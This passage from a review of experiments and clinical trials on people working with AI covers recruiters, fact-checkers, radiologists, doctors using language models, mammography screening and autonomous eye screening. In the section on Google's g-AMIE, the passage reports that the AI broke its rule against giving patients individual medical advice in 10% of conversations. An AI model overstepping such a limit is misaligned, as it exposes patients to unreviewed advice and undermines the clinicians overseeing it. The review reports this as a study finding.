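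The evidence that the better AI reduced effort is stronger. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, and 10 seconds longer than those with no AI. The weaker AI therefore seems to have made recruiters more careful than usual, while the better one made little difference. The number of clicks to reveal more of an application did not differ significantly, though, so recruiters with the weaker AI may have spent the extra time thinking about the same information.

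The 75%-accurate AI mostly helped recruiters who described themselves as experienced, raising their accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 points for the less experienced. With the perfect AI, the less experienced gained more, 16.8 points compared with 10.9. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced recruiters are readier to think for themselves, which helps when the AI is often wrong and hurts when it is always right. The estimates are imprecise because each subgroup was small, but they give reason not to assume that a senior reviewer will get the most out of a very good AI.

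### Whether the AI would have done better alone

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues that the recruiters' real mistake was to overrule the AI too often. The 85% AI alone would have made 85% of decisions correctly, but recruiters using it managed only 74.4%, so they changed about 11 more answers per 100 from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Recruiters using the 75% AI did about as well as it would have done alone. Even recruiters with the perfect AI rejected its advice in about 15% of cases, and they were wrong each time they did so.

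This criticism is convincing on accuracy. Unaided recruiters were right 72.3% of the time, so both imperfect AI systems were more accurate than the people using them, contrary to the model's assumption. The 75% AI was close to the recruiters' level, and pairing it with a person did no better than using the AI alone. With the 85% AI, adding the person lowered accuracy. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that adding a person worsens results when the AI is better than the person.

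Dell'Acqua favors keeping people involved because applicants can learn to game an algorithm and employers are reluctant to leave hiring to a machine. An employer who must have a person decide can't get the AI's 85% accuracy by letting it decide alone, and so still has to choose which AI to give that person. But a one-point difference that could be chance is a weak reason to choose the less accurate AI. Collins also notes that the recruiters' instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well". This wording, rather than the AI's accuracy, may have made people relax. If so, an employer could keep the better AI and describe it more cautiously.

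### Letting the AI decide only some cases

In Greenwood and colleagues' model, the person chooses which cases to hand to the AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) instead divides the cases by the AI's confidence and tests this on fact-checking. Online participants, who could search the web, judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true or false. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, and had no web access.

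The method needs the AI to give a calibrated probability, *x*, that each statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The researchers measured *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people judged correctly after seeing *x*. The AI should decide whenever its chance of being right is higher than *V*(*x*), and a person should decide the rest.

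When the AI put the probability at 50%, it could only guess, but people were right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had accepted its answer. The best rule was to let the AI decide alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, which left about 45% of statements to people.

The researchers worked out this rule with 1,501 participants and then tested it on about 2,000 others. The time column averages people's time over all statements, including those the AI decided.

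| Arrangement | Correct | People's time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48 s |
| People decide everything with AI advice | 72.3% | 45 s |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without advice | 74.7% | 16 s |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with advice | 74.9% | 20 s |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI was more accurate than using the AI alone or having people decide every case with its advice. Accuracy was only 1.6 points higher than with the AI alone, but people spent less than half as much time as when they decided every case. Showing people the AI's advice on the cases left to them added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant, because the advice was of little use on cases the AI was unsure about.

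The rule sets the threshold separately for each case. It was based on data about how people behaved at each level of the AI's confidence, as Peng and colleagues' theorem suggests it should be. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate overall than the unaided participants, but it was much more accurate on some statements and less accurate on others, so comparing averages would have hidden most of what the researchers needed to know.

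People did badly with a confident AI mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to give more weight to the AI's information would add only 0.1.

People also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was evenly split. This resembles what happened to the recruiters, but here the reduced effort did little harm, and people did better when they saw the AI's probability than when they didn't. The experiment does not support deliberately weakening an AI to keep its users alert.

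In August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the best division of cases between people and AI for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, assuming that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. The new model alone judged 86.4% of statements correctly. The best division would raise this only to 86.7%, with people deciding 14% of cases, so the benefit of adding people to this task had almost vanished within two years. Having people decide every case with the model's advice would lower accuracy to 83.0%. The model's true accuracy may be higher than measured, because the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

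### AI agents as teammates

AI agents often work with a person on longer tasks than fact-checking, which produces a yes-or-no answer. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly paired 2,234 people with another person or with an agent based on GPT-4o. In October 2024, each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an advertisement. Participants didn't learn whether their partner was human until afterward.

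People working with an agent produced 50% more advertisements per worker than people working in human pairs. But a human pair has two workers, so a person and an agent together made only about three advertisements for every four made by two people. The agent thus replaced part of what a second person would have contributed. The study didn't test people or agents working alone, so it can't show augmentation or complementarity.

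Independent raters scored the text from human–AI pairs 0.33 points higher on a seven-point scale and the pairs' images 0.13 points lower. They were about equally likely to say they would click on either group's advertisements. The researchers then ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them about 4.9 million times. Better text led to more clicks and better images reduced the cost of each click, so the two groups' advertisements performed similarly overall.

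People left 17% more of the work to an agent than to a human partner and made 62% fewer direct edits to the text. Those who correctly guessed that their partner was an AI were more likely to delegate. More delegation was associated with better text but not better images, and with more similar advertisements. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 19 studies of creative work and also found that using AI made the results slightly more similar. This may not matter to a company that needs one good advertisement, but a company that wants many different ideas to test could lose variety, and rating each advertisement separately wouldn't reveal the loss.

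On the overall measures, the agent appeared equal to a human partner, but only because those measures averaged its better writing with its worse images. An employer who relied on them would miss the more useful option of giving the text to the agent and the images to a person. Ju and Aral did not test that arrangement, but similar divisions of work were associated with better results in the 2026 meta-analysis.

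## Experiments with doctors using AI advice

Doctors are a harder test of AI advice than online participants checking Wikipedia statements, because doctors have trained for years in the task. Medicine also has clear grades of seniority, so researchers can see whether junior and senior doctors use the same advice differently. Most experiments use past or invented cases, which protects patients and lets researchers plant mistakes to see who notices them.

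### Planted errors on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how often radiologists reject a wrong suggestion. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. The researchers controlled the category suggested for each mammogram and made 12 of the suggestions wrong, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system.

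The first two columns of figures come from the study. The last one follows from them.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | AI accuracy above which the reader makes results worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

If *k* is the reader's accuracy when the AI is right, and *a* (the AI's accuracy) and *c* (the share of its errors that the reader corrects) are defined as before, the final accuracy is *a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × *c*. This is higher than the AI's accuracy only if *a* is below *c* / (*c* + 1 − *k*). If an AI chose the right category for 80% of mammograms, the final accuracy would be 68% with an inexperienced reader and 75% with a very experienced one.

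These figures count against using juniors to check AI, which a hospital might do because juniors are cheaper and the AI seems to do most of the work. The inexperienced readers corrected only about one wrong suggestion in five, and they also departed from about one right suggestion in five. A senior reviewer is clearly better, though even the very experienced readers gave the wrong answer in more than half of the cases with planted errors.

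The thresholds in the table are rough, because they assume readers would behave the same way however accurate the AI was. The study was small, with an average of nine radiologists in each group. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than a real system's mistakes. Diagnostic Imaging noted that the researchers did not compare these results to readings done without AI, so some of the fall in accuracy could reflect harder images. A wrong BI-RADS category is also not always a missed cancer, since neighboring categories can lead to similar care.

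Other studies also found that inexperienced readers were the most easily misled, but their results differ on how well experience protects readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

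In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases. Accuracy stayed about the same for advanced residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation. Both groups were still in training, so practice in the specific task may matter more than overall seniority. This fits with how hospitals entrust trainees with one activity at a time.

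An AI can also mislead doctors by failing to mark something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Readers also spent less time looking at the cancers. Reviewers of residents' overnight scans find omissions by examining the whole image again, but the lack of an AI mark seems to have discouraged readers in this study from doing so.

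Dratsch suggested remedies to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA): showing the probability of each AI output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. None is certain to work. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

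### Who gains from good advice

Accepting an AI's suggestions readily helps people when the AI is right and hurts them when it is wrong. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) measured both effects in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*. They asked 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, to sort images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Each person answered first alone and then with help from an image classifier.

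When the classifier showed a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, people's average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. The classifier's top answer was right about 77% of the time, so people with its help were about as accurate as the classifier alone. Showing only the probability that a lesion was malignant did not help people name the disease. Showing similar images with known diagnoses did not help either, and these took about three times as long to use.

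Less experienced people gained more, although the correlation with experience was weak (−0.18). Beginners changed 26% of their initial diagnoses after seeing the AI's answer, compared with 15% for experts. Experts gained from the advice when they were unsure of their first answer. When they were confident, they were usually right, and the advice made no measurable difference. Beginners tended to accept advice that contradicted their diagnosis even when they had been confident in it.

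The researchers then gave 155 people some faulty advice. They took images the classifier had diagnosed correctly and switched its probabilities to favor a random wrong diagnosis. The median person's accuracy, which had risen by 9.5 points with normal advice, fell by 6.3 points with the faulty advice. People at every level of experience did worse, including experts.

A more recent study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, also found that junior doctors gained more than consultants from a real AI. It raised junior residents' accuracy from 75.8% to 78.9% and senior residents' from 76.1% to 80.4%. Consultants went from 82.3% to 83.9%, which was not a statistically significant change. Both groups of residents were still less accurate with AI than consultants were without it, so a hospital that replaced a consultant with an assisted resident would have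 lost some accuracy.

### An AI better than most radiologists

The largest of these radiology experiments tested whether doctors benefit from an AI that is better than most of them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 system trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It gave a probability for each possible finding.

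The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some radiologists read X-rays from different patients in each condition, while others read the same patients' X-rays more than once. One group waited at least two weeks between readings so that they would be less likely to remember a case.

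Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the standard. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The test was demanding for the AI because the specialists had seen the clinical history, which the AI had not seen.

An ideal combination of a radiologist's judgment and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. But AI assistance did not significantly improve their accuracy on average. The gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they had not simply ignored the advice. Access to the clinical history did improve their accuracy, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

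On average, the gains and losses from AI assistance cancelled out. Assistance helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when the AI was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but hurt those who had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled a condition out.

### Why the advice didn't help

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model to the radiologists' estimates and found two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. This second mistake is the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues assumed in their model.

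The model works with odds, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A radiologist's final log-odds are

*b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (the radiologist's own log-odds)

Someone who combined the information correctly would give a weight of 1 both to their own knowledge and to whatever the AI added to it. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.88 for their own knowledge and 0.26 for the AI, and they treated all of the AI's evidence as new, even where it overlapped with what they already knew.

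Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 40%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above the usual 10%, the radiologist treats the AI's figure as further evidence of disease. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's estimate rises to about 50%, further from the AI's. But the AI may only have noticed the same shadow and found it less worrying, in which case the radiologist should have lowered the estimate. In the experiment, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although under the model they should have lowered them.

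The harm came from counting the same evidence twice. Giving the AI too little weight would not have made results worse by itself, because in the model a person who makes only that mistake still adjusts their judgment in the right direction, but by too little. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make some decisions worse unless they also learned what its opinion added to their own.

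### Dividing the X-rays

The researchers concluded that most cases should go to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. On X-rays that the AI confidently rated clear, its advice helped radiologists, but the AI alone did even better. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists who didn't see its advice did better than both the AI alone and radiologists who did see it.

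The best division of work between radiologists and AI also depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. The researchers calculated this division for airspace opacity, a cloudy area of the lung that can indicate pneumonia, assuming that a radiologist costs $10 a patient. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly all cases. If a missed case is very costly, radiologists should be involved in about 51% of cases, mostly without AI advice. Compared with having radiologists read every case, the most accurate division reduced errors and saved $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient.

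As with the fact-checkers, average accuracy alone would have hidden the cases that people handle better. But the radiology experiment tested only one older AI that could not explain its output, and participants had little time to learn how it behaved. The researchers found that many more cases should go to an assisted radiologist if radiologists learned to combine the information correctly.

### Which radiologists benefited

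Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analyzed 140 radiologists in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* and found that about 48% did better with AI. It is hard to tell in advance who will benefit, because years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict the effect. Experience may help radiologists reject planted errors without predicting how much they gain from advice that is usually right.

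Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, compared the unaided accuracy and calibration of all 227 radiologists on 15 findings. Calibration here means how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. Radiologists gained more from AI if they were less accurate than equally well-calibrated peers, or better calibrated than equally accurate peers.

The differences were small. Participants who were one standard deviation less accurate gained about 0.7 percentage points more, and those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 more. Average accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.6%. The link with calibration also lost statistical significance in several of Martin's alternative analyses. Still, the results suggest that an employer choosing people to work with an AI should test whether they know when they are likely to be wrong, which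 job grade doesn't measure.

### Doctors with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial from late 2023 in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references, and half had only the references. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the diagnoses, the reasoning for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

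| Who worked on the cases | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual references | 74% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The difference between physicians with and without access to the AI was not statistically significant, and neither residents nor fully qualified physicians clearly benefited. The AI alone scored far higher than the doctors who had access to it, so access was evidently not enough to make them adopt its better answers.

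This result doesn't show that GPT-4 could have replaced the doctors. The AI's score came from only three runs through the six cases, using a prompt that the researchers had refined. The test also left out work that a junior doctor has to do, because doctors had already interviewed the patients, chosen the relevant facts and written the summaries.

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a follow-up trial in which 92 physicians decided how to care for patients in five cases. This time GPT-4 raised doctors' scores, by about 6.5 points, and the AI alone did about as well as the doctors using it. The gap between doctor and AI was smaller than in the first trial, so overruling the AI may have lowered doctors' scores less. This explanation is uncertain because the two trials also involved different types of decisions.

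Later research has focused on how doctors use the model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study from September 2026, tested an AI that gave spoken suggestions while doctors questioned a simulated patient. The paper's review of earlier trials suggests that doctors benefit more when they have training in AI or when the model is built into a collaborative workflow. The study itself found a sign of overreliance on the AI.

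*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a language model's wrong recommendations. Comparing doctors with the AI alone means little in such a trial, because the researchers decide how often the AI is wrong. Sánchez considers the evidence that relying on AI impairs doctors too limited to show how large or lasting the effect is. But the trial casts doubt on whether training in AI is a sufficient safeguard for delegation.

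### Groups of doctors and language models

When a computer combines a language model's answers with those of a less accurate doctor, the result can be more accurate than the model alone. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined more than 40,000 diagnoses that physicians had made on over 2,100 written cases with diagnoses from five language models. Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than single physicians, groups of physicians, single models and groups of models.

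The researchers attributed the advantage to physicians and models making different kinds of errors. As in the rare-disease example, agreement between advisers with unrelated errors is strong evidence that their answer is right, especially in open-ended diagnosis, where two such advisers will seldom give the same wrong answer.

In a hypothetical example, two language models are each right in 70% of cases and a doctor in 60%. Their errors are independent, and no two of them ever give the same wrong diagnosis. A computer picks any diagnosis that at least two of them share, and otherwise follows the first model. The group is right whenever the first model is right, and also when the first model is wrong but the second model and the doctor are both right. The latter adds 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 12.6%, of cases, for a total of 82.6%. Replacing the doctor with a copy of the first model would lower the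 group's accuracy to 70%, even though the copy is more accurate than the doctor, because the first model and its copy would always outvote the second model.

Some cases are hard for both real doctors and models, so the benefit in practice is smaller. The arrangement also avoids automation bias, because the physicians diagnosed the cases without seeing the models' answers, but a hospital would lose that protection if it showed doctors the AI's diagnosis first. The arrangement also requires the hospital to pay for a doctor's opinion on every case. The models in the study are now old, and stronger ones might leave doctors with fewer errors to correct, as happened with the fact-checkers when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o.

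### An AI that interviews patients

Google tested an arrangement much closer to delegating to a junior. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had an AI called g-AMIE interview patients by text, write up the case and draft a message with a diagnosis and plan. The AI was not allowed to give patients individual medical advice. An experienced primary care doctor then reviewed and edited the work and decided whether to send the message or arrange a follow-up.

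Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario went to the AI, an early-career doctor, and either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant, who often work under a doctor's oversight. The clinicians followed the same rules as the AI, and the overseeing doctors didn't know whose work they were reviewing. The last row of the table follows from the paper's figures on edits that didn't improve the work.

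| Measure | AI | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Gave no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Overseer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Independent doctors rated the overall result favorably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Overseer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

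The AI also asked about 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, compared with 40% and 52% for the two human groups. By these measures, it easily passed the junior threshold.

The overseers' edits tended to improve the diagnoses of both human groups, but they improved the AI's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The AI therefore did better on diagnosis alone than with a doctor overseeing it. The overseers hadn't been told which cases came from the AI, so they could not have been reacting to an AI label. The edits probably hurt the AI's drafts because those drafts had fewer errors to fix, and more of their diagnoses were already good and could be made worse.

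The overseer could still be useful. The effect of edits on treatment plans was less clear, and overseers often added instructions to seek more urgent care, which could matter more to a patient than the order of a list of diagnoses. The AI broke the rule against giving medical advice in 10% of its conversations, and oversight at the end couldn't prevent this because nobody reviewed those messages before the patient saw them. The independent doctors thought that in most cases the overseers had failed to edit the notes appropriately.

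Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing the AI's work than doctors in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. They took slightly longer to review the AI's work than that of the human groups, probably because the AI's notes were wordier. A clinic could save a good deal of doctors' time this way, but less than one might expect from the AI's accuracy alone.

The study probably underestimates the human clinicians, because they don't normally interview patients by text while avoiding any advice, whereas the AI was designed to work this way. An AI judge scored the diagnoses, though doctors' ratings pointed the same way. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the early-career doctors on many measures. They had somewhat more years of practice and may have been more used to this kind of restricted interview. An AI that scored between the two groups would have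 passed or failed the junior threshold depending on which group the clinic chose as the baseline.

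## AI in real clinics: trials and service records

Outside experiments, clinics have used detection software and AI on real patients since the late 1990s. Their records show whether tools that perform well in tests also perform well in ordinary work, and whether patients benefit.

### Detection software in American mammography

Computer-aided detection is software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, raised its payments for the software. By 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and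 colleagues, 2015).

Early service records were discouraging. From 1998 to 2002, researchers followed 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted the software. At those seven, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared (specificity) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by 20%. The share of cancers they detected (sensitivity) rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase could have been due to chance, because only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with the software. Overall accuracy was significantly lower with the software.

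Defenders could reply that radiologists were still learning to use the software and many mammograms were still on film. So Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009.

| Measure | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
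| Sensitivity of the 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results. The last row is the most worrying because it compares the same radiologists with and without the software. About 5 in every 1,000 mammograms in the study were from women with cancer, so a difference of 6.3 points would mean roughly one more missed cancer for every 3,000 mammograms. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this result comes from a subgroup.

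In early laboratory studies, the software was good at marking cancers on selected mammograms. But in ordinary screening, cancers are rare and most marks are false. Under the most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues considered, the software would help find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while producing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. If a radiologist pursued just 1% of 3,000 false marks, 30 healthy women could be called back to find that one cancer. Radiologists who learned to dismiss nearly every mark would probably dismiss some correct ones too. Radiologists were also more likely to overlook a visible cancer if the software hadn't marked it, as in the eye-tracking experiment on mammograms.

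*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomized trial from 2008, was more favorable. It concluded that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two readers. Yet similar software made no measurable improvement in American practice and cost the United States more than $400 million a year. The settings differed, but a hospital that relied on the trial alone would have expected too much.

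### Sorting mammograms by risk

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could identify which mammograms needed a second reader. Researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) described the procedure and the early results. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score and first examined the image without any marks. If the score was 8 or higher, they then looked again with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. They were told to call back women in the highest 1% of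 risk unless the AI was obviously wrong, but they always made the final decision.

| AI risk score | Radiologists per mammogram | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Under the usual system, radiologists would give women in the top row as much attention as women in the bottom row. The AI directed the second reading to the 7% of women who had 85% of the detected cancers. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, which Lång and colleagues estimated would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

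*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for almost 106,000 women. The detection rates in the table come from Sánchez's review of the trial.

| Measure | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
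| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. The rate was 12% lower with AI, or about one fewer for every 4,800 women, but the uncertainty range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for less work, so AI-supported screening passed because the top of the range was below that limit. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quoted them as saying that the trial was too small to show that AI reduced interval cancers.

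The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity can rise even if just as many cancers appear later. Here it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever radiologists find more cancers at screening. If they had found 6.4 cancers and interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

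Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the patient. In the early results, radiologists with AI found 60 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 without it. Reassuringly, Gommers and colleagues also found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers. But the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women were treated unnecessarily.

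### Why the division of work may matter more than parity

In MASAI's early results, the radiologists did better than the AI would have done alone if it had used the same cutoff, clearing every woman with a score of 1 to 9 and calling back every woman with a score of 10. The AI would have missed the 36 cancers that radiologists found among the lower scores. It would also have called back 2,875 women, while the radiologists called back 861. A different cutoff would have reduced one of these problems and made the other worse.

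Other evidence suggests that AI had already matched specialists. In 2023, AuntMinnie reported a Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues in which AI alone, and AI with one radiologist, performed about as well as two radiologists. This is well above any junior threshold, but it doesn't establish which arrangement a screening program should choose. The same team also tested AI as a third reader, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Women above a preset AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had been concerned, and this did better than conventional reading.

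A more accurate AI may not help with the cases that matter most. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figure was 45.0% with the old version and 44.5% with the new one, so the AI had improved only on cancers that radiologists were already finding. The paper suggests that the accuracy of AI alone may be near its limit, and that the remaining problem is how best to combine it with radiologists.

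MASAI also deliberately used people's tendency to follow automation. Lång and colleagues expected a high score to make radiologists look harder and a low score to make them more willing to clear a healthy woman. The older American software gave radiologists thousands of marks to dismiss, while MASAI showed marks on only about 30% of mammograms. Early results showed no rise in false alarms, but Lång and colleagues warned that radiologists could rely on the AI too much over time.

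In the MASAI trial, only radiologists with more than two years of breast imaging experience could read alone, and 14 of the 16 had more than five years. Inexperienced readers were the worst at correcting planted errors on mammograms, so a hospital shouldn't assume that juniors would get the same results as MASAI's radiologists. All the trial's reading also took place at one center, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

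### An eye test without a clinician's review

In MASAI a radiologist still read every mammogram. Autonomous eye screening delegates the diagnosis itself to AI. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't treated in time. IDx-DR was the first AI in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and within seconds the system reports whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist.

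*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. The researchers set the accuracy targets in advance, with input from the FDA. They planned for a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. To succeed, the trial had to statistically rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less and a specificity of 77.5% or less.

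The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, and the researchers could fully analyze results for 819. The AI flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After the planned adjustments, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The AI flagged 37 of the 38 sight-threatening cases.

The researchers judged the AI against a stricter standard than an ordinary doctor's opinion. Certified photographers took three-dimensional images covering more than twice as much of the retina as the photographs given to the AI, and three experienced readers at a specialist center graded these images by majority vote. The clinic staff who took the photographs for the AI had four hours of training and no previous experience photographing eyes.

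In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes directly detected an average of 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. If the AI only had to match an eye doctor, a system that missed two-thirds of cases could therefore have been accepted. Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff (2025) argue in *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* that holding AI to the level of the average clinician might make care cheaper without making it much better. This is a good reason to measure AI against the truth, or the best available estimate of it, and not only against people. But the ophthalmologists' figures come from different groups of patients. The maker of IDx-DR also funded the trial, and Abràmoff is an author of both papers.

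The AI also checks for fewer diseases than a specialist does. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma. The AI flagged five of them for retinopathy and cleared the other six. Abràmoff and colleagues estimated that about two of those six might have glaucoma. A patient who skips the specialist because the AI found no retinopathy misses a chance to have another disease noticed.

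*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, notes that the system's maker, unusually, accepts liability for it by contract. The maker has therefore taken on some of the accountability that a junior doctor would normally carry. According to the review, the maker also reports that the system is used in more than 1,000 clinics.

### When the alternative is no test

Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as doctors recommend. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to either an AI eye exam during a diabetes appointment or a referral to an eye specialist and an explanation of why the exam mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed an exam. In the referral group, 18 of the 82 people analyzed (22%) did so within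 six months.

Attendance can matter more than accuracy. Suppose 100 young people have retinopathy. If 22 of them see a specialist who never misses a case, the specialist finds 22 cases. If all 100 have an AI exam with the adult trial's sensitivity of 87%, the AI finds 87. The AI would find more cases than the specialist at any sensitivity above 22%.

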